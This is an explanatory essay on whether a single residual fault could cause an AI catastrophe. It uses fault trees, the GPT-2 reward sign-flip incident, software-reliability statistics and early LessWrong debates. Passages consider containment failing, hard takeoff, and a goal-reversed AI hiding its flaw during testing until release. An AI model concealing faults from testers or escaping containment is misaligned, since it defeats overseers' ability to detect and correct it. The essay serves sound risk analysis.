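# Whether an AI catastrophe could come from a single bug or would need a whole project to fail

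## The two claims and where they were first argued

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much would have to go wrong for an AI system to cause a catastrophe, by which they usually mean human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The disagreement is about systems that outperform people at most kinds of work. Some writers point out that a few mistakes always remain in software after testing, and argue that one such mistake could be enough in such a system. Others answer that a project able to build one would employ many trained people who check one another's work, so a catastrophe would require the project's engineering and management to fail together.

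A bug, or fault, is a mistake in a system's code, settings, data or training set-up that can make it behave wrongly. A fault that remains after review and testing is called a residual fault. Many residual faults stay in software for years and never cause a failure, which is when the system does something it should not.

### The August 2010 exchange

An early version of the argument took place in August 2010, in the comments under *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning whose members often discussed AI. The post was about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The author, then a graduate student in pure mathematics, worried that SIAI's staff were putting people off thinking about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, by making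 claims that outsiders found hard to believe. In 2014 the author added a note that the post had rested on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of SIAI.

One commenter in the thread described what they took to be the default scenario. A start-up or a big company develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to sell it. The company tries and fails to control the system, which escapes and is so far beyond human power that the commenter called it a god. One reader thought the word "god" was terrible publicity. A sceptic objected to the word "default", asked whether the scenario assumed incompetent engineers, and requested the best argument that engineers would predictably fail at work on which lives depend.

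A third participant replied that failure does not require incompetence, and that building something new "is pretty near a sufficient condition" for failure. Engineers had understood bridge design for thousands of years, this commenter argued, yet a slight variation on it still ended in disaster. The sceptic pointed to space flight and early aviation as signs that engineers are rather good at not killing people, and called the scenario of a bug that destroyed the world "pretty incredible".

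Those two replies are more compatible than they seem. Good engineers may often fail at new things, but their failures may seldom kill many people. When a bridge falls, the damage stays local and the next designer learns from it. The two sides needed to settle whether the first serious failure of a powerful AI would be like that or would leave nobody able to learn from it.

The sceptic thought a virus seemed slightly more likely than a bug to destroy the world, and even that did not seem very likely, but did not call a world-ending bug impossible. Another reader asked whether anyone had compared the two dangers in print. The sceptic did not know, but thought that malicious software was probably the most prominent source of damage in computing, and noted that harmful bugs were often the ones that let it in. The sceptic added that people more or less knew how to avoid most harmful bugs, but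 either nobody cared enough to bother or the US National Security Agency liked computers to be insecure. This remark supports the sceptic's case less than it might seem to. It suggests that dangerous bugs can be avoided, but if organisations leave familiar kinds of bug in place because removing them is too much trouble, safety depends on more than their engineers' skill.

The size of the project came up more directly in another exchange on the forum. One commenter doubted that a group's size alone would make it unlikely to build a murderous machine, and observed that engineering became a regulated profession only after several big disasters. The other commenter distinguished the claim that large groups will be the ones to build machine intelligence from the claim that such groups are unlikely to build one that destroys all humans. This commenter accepted that some people might well die, and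 argued only against the idea that everyone would. Microsoft was the commenter's favourite example of a computer company gone bad, but even a Microsoft superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) seemed unlikely to kill everybody.

### The "Scary Idea"

On 29 October 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published the essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also carried. The Singularity Institute (SIAI) had helped to fund his open-source AGI project, OpenCog, in 2008, and he had for a time held the title of director of research there. Readers influenced by SIAI had since filled the comments on his blog with hopes that OpenCog would fail, because they considered building an AGI without a proof of its safety much the same as killing everyone.

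That was the Scary Idea: anyone who makes progress towards advanced AGI without a "provably non-dangerous" design will very probably bring about the end of the human race. Goertzel had not found a clear argument for it in writing, so he put one together from four ingredients:

- A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile. An AGI with roughly human values may therefore not be good enough, and could quickly drift into having little or no respect for them.
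- Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely. In a hard takeoff the system improves itself again and again, its intelligence rises enormously, and people have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff from any design without a proof of friendliness will very likely produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense for anyone who accepted these premises. He found the first reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He thought human values were fairly robust, because they had changed a great deal over time and already took many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely before some system had plainly shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He was unsure how likely the fourth premise was. He also doubted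 that anyone could produce the proof. A mathematical proof about a real machine depends on assumptions about physics that may turn out wrong, and nobody knows how to turn an everyday notion like "safety" into a precise goal that a proof could address. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on affordable hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

The Scary Idea is mostly about specification errors, which are mistakes in what the makers ask a system to do, rather than bugs in how they build it. It matters for the single-bug question because of its second and third ingredients. If values are fragile, a small error in a system's aims can be as bad as a large one. If takeoff is hard, there is very little time between the first sign of trouble and the point after which nobody can correct it. Someone who rejects both will tend to see a leftover fault in an AI like one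 anywhere else, as something to notice and repair. Goertzel's doubts were about minds and values, while the August sceptic's were about engineers, and a person can share one set of doubts without the other.

Goertzel also said that showing a frightening outcome is possible is very different from showing it is likely. A LessWrong reader objected that likelihood is the wrong test, because an unlikely outcome can still deserve action if enough is at stake. Another reader replied that Goertzel had not argued otherwise. Goertzel had in fact written that the idea was worth keeping in mind.

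### Risk analysis and residual risk

Engineers use risk analysis for dangers that are unlikely but severe. Analysts list the hazards and estimate the probability and severity of each. They choose precautions, then repeat the estimates assuming those precautions are in place. The remaining risk, called the residual risk, is almost never zero, so somebody with authority has to decide whether to accept it.

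Suppose one hazard has a one in ten chance each year of killing 100 people, and another has a one in ten thousand chance of killing 100,000. Multiplying probability by severity gives ten expected deaths a year for each, but an analyst who looked only at likely events would miss the second. This method works poorly for extinction, because there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability and nobody would survive to learn from it. Two careful analysts could study the same AI project and reach estimates of its residual risk that differ by a factor of a thousand, with no agreed way to find out which is closer.

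Residual risk also differs from the number of residual faults. A word processor with thousands of faults may pose almost no danger, while an AI system with a single remaining fault might be very dangerous if that fault affected the system's goals and the system had the means to achieve them.

### How a company builds an AI system

Developers write only part of a modern AI system line by line, so the usual idea of a bug, a wrong line in a program, fits only that part. Their code defines a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers and a rule for turning an input into an output. They also collect data, much of it text. During training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more probable, and the process repeats an enormous number of times. In a later round, people or other AI models score the network's answers,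 and the algorithm uses those scores, called a reward signal, to push the network towards the behaviour the company wants.

Companies can put that behaviour in writing. *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, describes such a document, the Spec, as a list of dos and don'ts, goals and principles. But nobody programs the Spec into the network line by line. The scenario quotes OpenAI as saying that the process is more like training a dog than like ordinary programming. Developers who want to know why a model did something cannot read the answer off the code. They form a theory from its past behaviour and use that theory to guess what it will do in a new situation.

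Before release, the company's staff, and sometimes outsiders, test what the model can do, whether it will help with dangerous requests, and how it behaves under pressure. After release, the company can monitor how people use the model, change it, or withdraw it.

Faults can enter at any of these stages. Kendiukhov (2026), in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, recalls a coding error at OpenAI that flipped the sign of a model's reward signal, so training pushed in the wrong direction. Data can be wrong, or somebody can tamper with it. The Spec may set the wrong requirements. Evaluation can miss whatever the testers did not think to try, which matters a good deal for systems whose behaviour comes from training. In the discussion of *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI*, a LessWrong post of February 2026, one commenter was willing to believe that developers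 could make language models 99.99% reliable at a specific task in a specific situation. The commenter added that the same models sometimes behave erratically in strange situations, and that despite years of work by developers, users could still trick every model into ignoring its safety training.

A residual fault in an AI system may be a tendency spread across billions of learned numbers, rather than an error in any line of code, and it may appear only in circumstances that nobody tested. This gives some support to the worry about leftover errors, because there are more places where an error could go unnoticed. It also makes the meaning of "one bug" less clear.

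### Both claims at full strength

The claim that one error could be enough rests on the limits of testing, which can find faults but cannot show that none are left. If a system can act faster than its overseers or work around them, some of the faults it might contain would lead to harm that no later check could stop and nobody could undo. The developers cannot know that all the faults they missed are harmless. A competent project could therefore follow good practice throughout and still end in catastrophe, even if most bugs were harmless. Testing such a system might also be dangerous in itself.

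The August sceptic argued from the competence of engineers. A stronger version of that argument is based on the whole project. Building so powerful a system would take a large organisation with reviewers, testers, security staff and managers who have to approve each step. Its staff would analyse the risks, looking specifically for faults that could be fatal, and would set up several checks against each one. A fault could lead to catastrophe only if the reviewers and tests missed it, the people monitoring the system then misread what it was doing, and those with the power to shut it down acted too late or not at all. This would be a systemic failure, a breakdown of the project's engineering and management as a whole. Someone can hold this view and still accept that software always contains bugs and that AI accidents can kill people.

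The second claim is about what a catastrophe would require, not how likely one is. It is reassuring only if whole projects rarely fail. Kendiukhov argues that humanity's response to AGI may be extremely incompetent, and that many existing scenarios assume too much competence. Someone could agree with that, accept that only a systemic failure could end in catastrophe, and become more worried.

The two claims call for different precautions. If one leftover error can be enough to cause a catastrophe, more ordinary testing reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because some faults will always get through. The alternatives are to prove a design safe before building it, to limit what any system can reach so that no single fault can do irreversible harm, or not to build it. In 2010 SIAI favoured proof, and according to Goertzel its research group did no practical AGI work for that reason. The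 institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its 2025 introduction to the subject, *The Problem*, argues against building superintelligence at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can do so without destroying themselves. One reader of *The Problem* objected that its overall case depends on a very fast takeoff, a premise Goertzel had doubted fifteen years earlier.

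If a catastrophe would require a whole project to fail, the most useful work is on organisations. They would need independent reviewers, staff with the authority to stop a release, honest reporting of near misses, and rules that hold when a competitor is about to launch first. Development could go ahead under those conditions, and Goertzel had proposed something similar. Researchers would build early systems such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and scientists' helpers, and study their ethics as well as their cognition. They would use the results to develop a theory of AGI, and humanity would then decide together whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world. Goertzel was more worried about malicious people getting hold of early AGI than about a hard takeoff. He also saw that believers in the Scary Idea would reject the plan because they thought one of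 the early systems might take off before anyone had a theory to judge it by.

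## What it means for one bug to cause a catastrophe

People who disagree about whether one bug could lead to catastrophe may mean different things by "bug" and "cause". A bug can be a mistake in a line of code or a bad tendency a model picked up in training. Someone who calls it the cause may mean that it started the accident, that the accident would not have happened without it, or that it was enough on its own. Only the last meaning conflicts with the view that a whole project would have to fail.

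### Faults, failures and specification errors

Suppose a hospital orders a program that calculates drug doses from a patient's weight, which nurses may enter in kilograms or pounds. A programmer forgets to convert the pounds, and the program now has a fault. If the testers enter only kilograms, they will miss it, and it becomes a residual fault. The failure occurs when a nurse enters 150 pounds and the program recommends a dose for someone weighing 150 kilograms, more than twice what the patient should have. If every ward weighs its patients in kilograms, the fault may never cause a failure.

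Now suppose the programmers make no mistakes, but the hospital forgot to tell them that patients with weak kidneys need smaller doses. The program does what the hospital asked for and can still kill someone, because of what is called a specification error. Testers who compare the program with its written requirements will not find the error, because the program meets them, so somebody has to notice that the requirements are wrong.

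### What counts as a bug in a trained model

These definitions fit the code that trains a model better than they fit the trained model. Nobody intended any of the model's learned numbers to have a particular value, so nobody can call one of them a mistake. People can only say that the model as a whole behaves badly.

Testers may not agree on whether a language model's output is bad. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to write text that people preferred. In one task, people read a passage from a book and chose the most positive and happy of four continuations. When two of the paper's authors judged the same examples, they picked the same continuation about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A tester who disliked one of these continuations might simply have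 different taste, whereas anyone would agree that a program that mistakes pounds for kilograms is wrong.

The same researchers trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The models copied whole sentences 98% of the time for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts. The researchers had told the people rating the summaries to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying, and some raters may have looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. The copying looks like a specification error, and no mistake in the code caused it. It also had a benefit, as the researchers judged 29 out of 30 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 19 out of 30 from a model trained on summaries written by people.

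One mistake in the training code can alter every learned number. Correcting the code afterwards does not repair the model, so engineers must train it again. It makes sense to count this as one bug, because people made one mistake. It is harder to say how many faults a model has when it picks up bad tendencies from its data and nobody can identify a mistake that caused them.

Some people doubt that ordinary bugs could make an AI dangerous. *Learning to get things right first time*, an online post, proposed that programmers practise writing code that has to work without testing, because there might also be only one chance to give an AI good values. One commenter suspected that coding errors would produce a crash, nonsense or an AI that did not work, and that an error that turned an AI into a killer would be much subtler. The post's author agreed that the danger lay mainly in failing to specify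 the right things in a complicated situation, but thought the practice would help because this was similar enough to programming. Another commenter wondered about treating almost every way an AGI could go wrong as some sort of bug, partly because computer scientists might accept the idea more easily. That would make it easier to defend the claim that a bug could cause a catastrophe, but only because "bug" would mean almost any failure.

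Most coding errors probably do cause only crashes or nonsense, as the objection says. A program that reads the wrong file does not usually become good at some other task. The dangerous exception would be an error that changes a system's goal but leaves its abilities intact, like the one the GPT-2 researchers accidentally made.

### Starting an accident and being enough for it

Whether an error like that caused an accident depends on what else had to go wrong. For example, a boiler might have a controller that turns the burner on and off, and a relief valve that lets steam out if the pressure gets too high. If a bug in the controller leaves the burner on and the valve has rusted shut, the boiler bursts.

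The bug started the accident by leaving the burner on. Without the bug, the pressure would have stayed normal and there would have been no accident. But the bug was not enough by itself. The accident also needed the rust, because a working valve would have let the steam out. One investigator could therefore blame the programmers and another the maintenance staff, and both could be right.

An accident can therefore depend on a bug and still be a systemic failure. Suppose a manager had put off replacing the valve to save money, an inspector had signed the form without looking, and the operator had silenced an alarm. The explosion would not have happened without the bug, but any one of those three people could also have prevented it by acting properly.

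A bug is enough by itself to cause a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have happened even if everyone else had done their jobs well. To refute the claim that a catastrophe would need a whole project to fail, one has to show that a bug can be enough in this sense. Showing that a bug started an accident, or that the accident would not have happened without the bug, does not refute the claim.

People can also disagree about what counts as "enough." If the boiler never had a relief valve, a bug that left the burner on would be enough to burst it. But somebody chose to build it without a valve, and most engineers would call that a much worse mistake than the bug. Two people could agree about every fact and still disagree about whether one error caused the explosion, because one treats the missing valve as part of the normal situation and the other as part of what went wrong.

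### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Engineers draw fault trees to make these assumptions explicit. They write the accident at the top and work downwards, asking at each step which events could produce the one above. An AND gate means all the events beneath it must happen, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

For a boiler with a relief valve, suppose that either a bug in the controller or a broken pressure sensor could leave the burner on. The boiler then bursts only if the valve is stuck. A crack in the wall could also burst it at normal pressure, whatever the valve does. The tree amounts to this formula:

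burst = crack OR ((bug OR broken sensor) AND stuck valve)

Multiplying out the brackets gives:

burst = crack OR (bug AND stuck valve) OR (broken sensor AND stuck valve)

Each of the three alternatives is a minimal cut set, a combination of events that is enough to produce the accident but would not be if any one of them were removed. The bug, the broken sensor and the stuck valve together would also burst the boiler, but that combination is not minimal, because the bug and the stuck valve are enough without the sensor. It shows how a bug can be present in an accident that would have happened anyway. The crack is a single point of failure, a minimal cut set with only one member, but the bug can burst the boiler only if the valve is also stuck.

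Without a relief valve, nothing can relieve the pressure, so the condition "stuck valve" can be treated as always true and drops out of the formula. The minimal cut sets are then the crack, the bug and the broken sensor, each on its own. The designers made the bug a single point of failure by leaving out one check. The claim that one bug could be enough to cause an AI catastrophe means that the other conditions drop out in the same way, either because nobody built the checks or because no check would work against such a powerful system.

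A fault tree leaves out the order of events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, describes a companion method called event tree analysis that works forwards. Analysts begin with an event such as a loss of coolant in a nuclear reactor, then draw a branch for the success or failure of each safety system and operator action. Event trees are better for tracing what could follow from a bug, but minimal cut sets are better for checking whether the bug alone could cause a catastrophe.

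### Barrett and Baum's fault tree for an AI catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the method to AI. Both were at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and a journal published their paper in 2017. Their tree covers one kind of scenario, in which people build a "seed AI" that improves itself until it is superintelligent, gains enough power to dominate the world, and uses that power to cause a catastrophe. Six conditions all have to hold:

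- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
- People build a seed AI.
- Containment fails, where containment means any measure that keeps the AI from gaining decisive power over humanity.
- People's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

Because an AND gate connects these conditions, a coding error could not cause the catastrophe unless the other conditions held too. But some of them can hold without anyone making a mistake. Whether an AI can become superintelligent this way is a fact about the world, and building a seed AI is the project's goal. The two conditions about the AI's own conduct are disputed. Some writers have suggested that a sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative by itself. Barrett and Baum respond by citing the AI researcher Steve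 Omohundro, who argued that even an AI built only to play chess well might hoard the world's resources to play better. They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that nobody could deter a superintelligence that had decisive power.

If we accept Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments and assume that someone will build a seed AI, a catastrophe still requires two failures: containment must fail, and so must the attempts to make the AI's goals safe. Barrett and Baum list five ways the second failure could happen: nobody tries to make the goals safe, the theory behind the attempt is wrong, the developers implement it incorrectly (for example, through a coding error), an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. They connect these with an OR gate, meaning that any one of them is enough. A coding error could therefore ruin an attempt to give the AI safe goals even if the theory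 was perfect, but containment would still have to fail before the AI could cause a catastrophe.

How easily containment fails depends on another gate, which the paper describes in two inconsistent ways. Developers might limit the AI's self-improvement, or they might confine the superintelligence that results. In one sentence, containment fails if either measure fails. In the next, the AI gains decisive power if it becomes superintelligent and nobody contains it, which requires both measures to fail. The second version makes more sense, because an AI that never becomes superintelligent does not need the stronger confinement, and a superintelligence that cannot get out has not gained decisive power. It also makes it harder for a single error to cause a catastrophe.

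Barrett and Baum left two other gates open, labelling them "AND/OR?". One connects the safety measures that developers build in beforehand with those they take while the AI improves itself. The other connects four kinds of measures that developers might build in: safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI changes, openness to correction during training, and anything else. Nobody knew whether one good measure would make up for failures in the rest or whether an AI would need all of them.

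The choice of gates makes a large difference. There are five items if the measures taken during self-improvement count as one. If any one of the five is enough to keep the goals safe, all five have to fail before the goals become unsafe, so there is one minimal cut set with five members. If the AI needs all five, each is a minimal cut set on its own, and a serious error in any of them makes the goals unsafe. For example, an AI with safe but unstable goals might lose them as it improved itself. Barrett and Baum identified the combination of measures needed for safe goals as a key uncertainty.

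The fault tree has no probabilities because many of them were too uncertain. A decade later, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, it is still difficult to use analyses of catastrophic AI risk directly to decide which precautions matter most or how much risk to accept. Even without probabilities, the tree makes clear that anyone who thinks one coding error could be enough is assuming the other conditions in the tree would already hold, and has to explain why.

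### The GPT-2 sign error

OpenAI's accident with GPT-2 is small enough to trace in full. After people had chosen among GPT-2's continuations, Ziegler and colleagues trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict those choices by giving each continuation a score. They then trained GPT-2 to write continuations with high scores.

GPT-2 could have earned high scores with incoherent text that happened to please the reward model. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the score:

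R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the opening passage, y is the continuation and r is the score from the reward model. The term π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would write that continuation, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would have. If training has made the model far more likely to write a certain text, the ratio of π to ρ is large and so is the penalty. The number β sets how much the penalty counts. The logarithm of the ratio, averaged over the text that the new model writes, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

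The penalty encouraged varied output and kept the model close to text on which the reward model's scores were reliable. It also kept the continuations coherent and on topic, which mattered because the raters were judging style.

When the researchers reorganised their code, they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish. If the whole formula changes sign, the penalty becomes a bonus, and the model earns more the further it moves from natural language. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out for that term. In effect, training pushed the model to maximise:

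−r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

It still favoured natural English, but now the kind that people would like least. Some invented figures show the difference. In each of the last three columns, training favours the text with the highest number.

| Continuation | Score | Penalty | Intended reward | Whole reward reversed | Effect of the GPT-2 bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheerful sentence | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
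| Gibberish | 1 | 6 | −5 | 5 | −7 |
| A sexually explicit passage | −3 | 0.5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative. With the signs reversed, the model quickly learned to write nothing but sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues called the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

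OpenAI has not explained how one mistake reversed both signs. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a January 2024 video script by a writer called Jai, offers a plausible guess. A programmer may have deleted a minus sign from a value that the code used twice, once to calculate the penalty and again to calculate the total. The penalty would then change sign twice and keep its original sign, while the score would change sign once. The incident fits the definition of a fault better than it illustrates developers failing to specify what they want, which is how the script treats it. The researchers' instructions to the raters clearly asked for happy text, but the code trained the model to do the opposite.

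The commenter who expected crashes and nonsense had thought this kind of error unlikely. The penalty meant to keep the model's writing sensible still worked, so the model could still write English after its aim reversed. One case cannot show how common such errors are, but the researchers' surprise suggests that they are unusual.

A fault tree for the accident has a model that writes only explicit text as its top event:

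- The training run ends with a model that writes only explicit text (AND)
  - A code change reverses the signs
  - Nobody catches the mistake before the run begins
  - Nobody stops the run (AND)
    - The authors are asleep
    - The raters have no way to stop training
    - No automatic alarm stops it

The tree has one minimal cut set, with five members. The bug started the accident and was necessary for it, but on this tree it was not sufficient. Hardly any of the other members were mistakes in the ordinary sense, though. People sleep at night, and in 2019 a research team had little reason to monitor a text generator around the clock. If the team's normal way of working is taken as given, the conditions about sleep and missing alarms drop out of the set, as the relief valve did, and any bug that got past the researchers' checks before the run was enough to ruin it.

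Ziegler and colleagues thought a process like Toyota's Andon cord, which would let any rater stop training that was going wrong, could have prevented the accident. The late discovery seems to have been more than bad luck, because in experiments where people rated new text while training continued, the team often noticed a drop in rating quality only after a run was over. That set-up combined three tasks (collecting ratings, training the reward model and training GPT-2), and a bug in any one of them would break the whole process, so a fault tree would place the three bugs under an OR gate.

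If the tree had harm to the public at the top, it would also have to include someone releasing the model after training, either without reading what it wrote or after reading it and not caring. The researchers did read the output, and they did not release the bad model. One reader of *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* remarked that the actual harm was some annoyed content moderators, far less than the harm from a mining accident that kills people.

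### The August 2020 exchange

In August 2020 a LessWrong commenter called Anirandis asked whether a similar bug could survive in an AGI. The worry was about outcomes worse than extinction, because a reversed AGI might work towards whatever its makers most wanted to avoid. Anirandis still expected the developers to notice such a complete reversal well before they deployed the system, because they would test it intensively and anyone capable of building an AGI with good goals would be extremely careful. The GPT-2 team had been asleep, which showed that they were not being as careful as they could have been.

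Another commenter answered that people can also introduce errors after the tests, when they update a system or change its settings, and that such mistakes cause a large share of major failures at cloud computing companies. The commenter added that an error during training might take effect too fast for anyone to react, recalling that AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games, had trained in about two hours. With a larger computer, a developer might make a change, take a short bathroom break and return too late to stop it. Anirandis replied that having only one person watch an AGI would be gross negligence.

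The other commenter also argued more generally that many organisations with careful developers, automated tests and tools that check for absurd results still have disasters, because every kind of safeguard sometimes fails and occasionally they all fail at once. They added that an attempt to make something safer can even cause the accident, as when welders trying to secure a warehouse made it explode. Anirandis accepted that such combinations happen, but thought the original error is generally subtler than one that makes a system do the complete opposite of what its makers intended.

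The two commenters were describing much the same minimal cut set: the bug, the tools' failure to catch it, and people's failure to notice what the system was doing. They disagreed about how often all of these would occur together, which depends partly on whether one condition, such as haste, could make several checks fail at once. Even the commenter who took the danger more seriously was describing a project in which every safeguard had failed, which fits the claim that a catastrophe would need a systemic failure.

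An obvious reversal is dangerous only if nobody looks in time, so the two sides also argued about timing. One participant expected serious risks to begin during training, when a system does most of its learning, has the most computing power and first becomes intelligent enough to be dangerous. Checking it after training would then be too late. The same participant thought it was fine that the GPT-2 team slept, since the risks were low, and did not consider it strong evidence about OpenAI's future practices. But computing time is expensive, so companies were unlikely to stop training every night. Anirandis expected people to monitor a system as important as an AGI at all hours.

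Monitoring works less well if the system hides the problem. Somebody suggested that a reversed AGI might realise it was being tested and behave well until its release. Anirandis thought this would require the reversal to happen fairly late in training, when the system was already clever enough to conceal it. This is a good reply for an error like OpenAI's, which affects training from the start, because the bad behaviour should appear while the system is still too weak to hide it. The reply does not cover a reversal that happens when the system is already capable.

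Anirandis came to worry more about errors after release. In one example, which Anirandis credited to the writer Gwern, a programmer reverses the meaning of a true-or-false setting in a database and forgets to update some of the programs that read it. A system still learning from the database then starts to worsen what it should improve.

For this reason Anirandis wanted designs in which a reversed sign, whatever its cause, could not lead to the worst outcomes. Anirandis quoted one idea from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. Let U be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is, and let X be something trivial that the AI can set to either 1 or −1. The developers tell the AI to maximise X times U, so it sets X to 1 and makes the world as good as it can, for a result close to 1. If a bug makes it minimise the product instead, it sets X to −1 and still makes the world as good as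 it can, for a result close to −1.

Another proposal, from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, was to make the AI strongly dislike something harmless, so that a reversed AI would pursue that harmless thing instead of causing suffering. Anirandis found the idea promising but noticed that it would work only if the bug reversed everything the AI valued. Armstrong's arithmetic has a similar weakness. If U combines several things people care about and a bug reverses just one of them, the AI will aim for a world that is bad in some respect, whichever value it gives to X.

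## The argument that one leftover error is enough

Anyone who thinks one leftover error could be enough has to explain why no check would stop it. The case for this view is scattered over many essays and comment threads, but it needs five premises:

1. Complex software keeps some faults after review and testing.
2. Some faults change what an AI aims at without making it less capable.
3. Nobody can safely test the complete system under the conditions that matter.
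4. An AI with a mistake in its goals would not want to repair it.
5. Some errors are unrecoverable, meaning that nobody can undo their effects.

Engineers usually survive their mistakes because they can test a system, repair it and, if it still fails, build another. Under the last three premises, they would not have those chances.

### Faults that survive testing

Most programmers accept that large programs contain faults, but testing can tell them little about the last few. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reproduce figures from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who removed bugs from a program one at a time and measured how often it still failed. The program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first repair, 0.26% after the third, and 0.077%, or about one in 1,300, after the sixth. At that last rate,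 a flight controller that reads ten inputs a second would still fail about every two minutes. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of another program on a million inputs, and on average a version failed on seven inputs in every 10,000.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, were interested in software that people's lives depend on, such as aircraft controls. The strictest requirements allowed a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Suppose the software has the same small probability p of failing on each input and receives K inputs an hour. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is then:

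P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

If P is one in a billion and t is ten hours, the average time to failure, 1/(Kp), is about 10 billion hours. To check that figure directly, testers would have to run the software until it failed. With several copies running at once, the expected wait is 10 billion hours divided by the number of copies. The row for a million copies is an addition to the 1993 figures.

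| Copies on test | Expected hours to first failure | Expected years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 1.14 million |
| 10 | 1 billion | 114,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 114 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1.14 |

Even then the testers would have seen only one failure, which is too few for a confident estimate. Fixing bugs along the way does not help enough. In Nagel and Skrivan's program, each repair tended to cut the failure rate to about a quarter of what it had been. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the requirement. Testers could expect to wait 340,000 years for the last of them to appear.

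A long run without failures also proves less than people tend to assume. For someone who starts by considering every failure rate equally likely, a system that has run for T hours without failing has a T/(T + t) chance of running another t hours without failing. Ten years without a failure therefore give only an even chance of ten more. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that Littlewood and Strigini, who studied the same problem in 1993, also concluded that there are limits to the reliability anyone can confirm in software. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most demanding class of system, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

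The best objection to this arithmetic, from the table's last row, is that an AI company can run a vast number of copies of a model and might collect 10 billion hours in about 14 months. Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies. But those hours count only if the copies work under real operating conditions, somebody can tell whether each answer is right, and the company does not change the model in the meantime. Hours spent helping with homework, for example, would not count as hours in charge of a laboratory's computers.

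None of this shows that a particular program fails often. The program might even be perfect, though testers couldn't prove it. The premise is therefore stronger as a claim about what developers can know than as a claim that a dangerous fault exists.

### Proof instead of testing

Formal proof can rule out some faults without an impossible number of hours of testing. A programmer writes down a property that a program should have, then proves that the program has it for every possible input, while software called a proof assistant checks each step. If the proof succeeds, the program has no faults of the kind that the property rules out. This is a direct objection to the premise that some faults always remain.

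For a long time the easiest reply was that proving programs correct took too much work. In the autumn of 2010 a LessWrong commenter who programmed for a living wrote that proof assistants had made it feasible to prove whole programs correct, though not yet easy. AI has since made computer-checked proofs far easier to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. People had expected this to take years. Dozens of AI agents, which are copies of a model that work largely on their own, finished it in 11 days and wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean.

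Two months later, 1,000 agents repeated the work in 30 hours, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports that it took 28.7 hours, that the models generated a third as much text as before, and that the finished proof was a seventh of the length. These were proofs about numbers, but programmers use the same kind of tool for proofs about software, and the agents took over the labour that made such proofs expensive.

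A proof covers only what somebody specified. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement as written, but not that the statement is the one its author meant. If someone had mistyped Fermat's theorem so that it applied only when n was both greater than 2 and less than 2, Lean would have accepted a very short proof, because no such number exists. Anthropic therefore used a separate tool to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. iXBT reports that for the November run, the company gave the agents the theorem, 59 intermediate results to prove and the definitions they needed.

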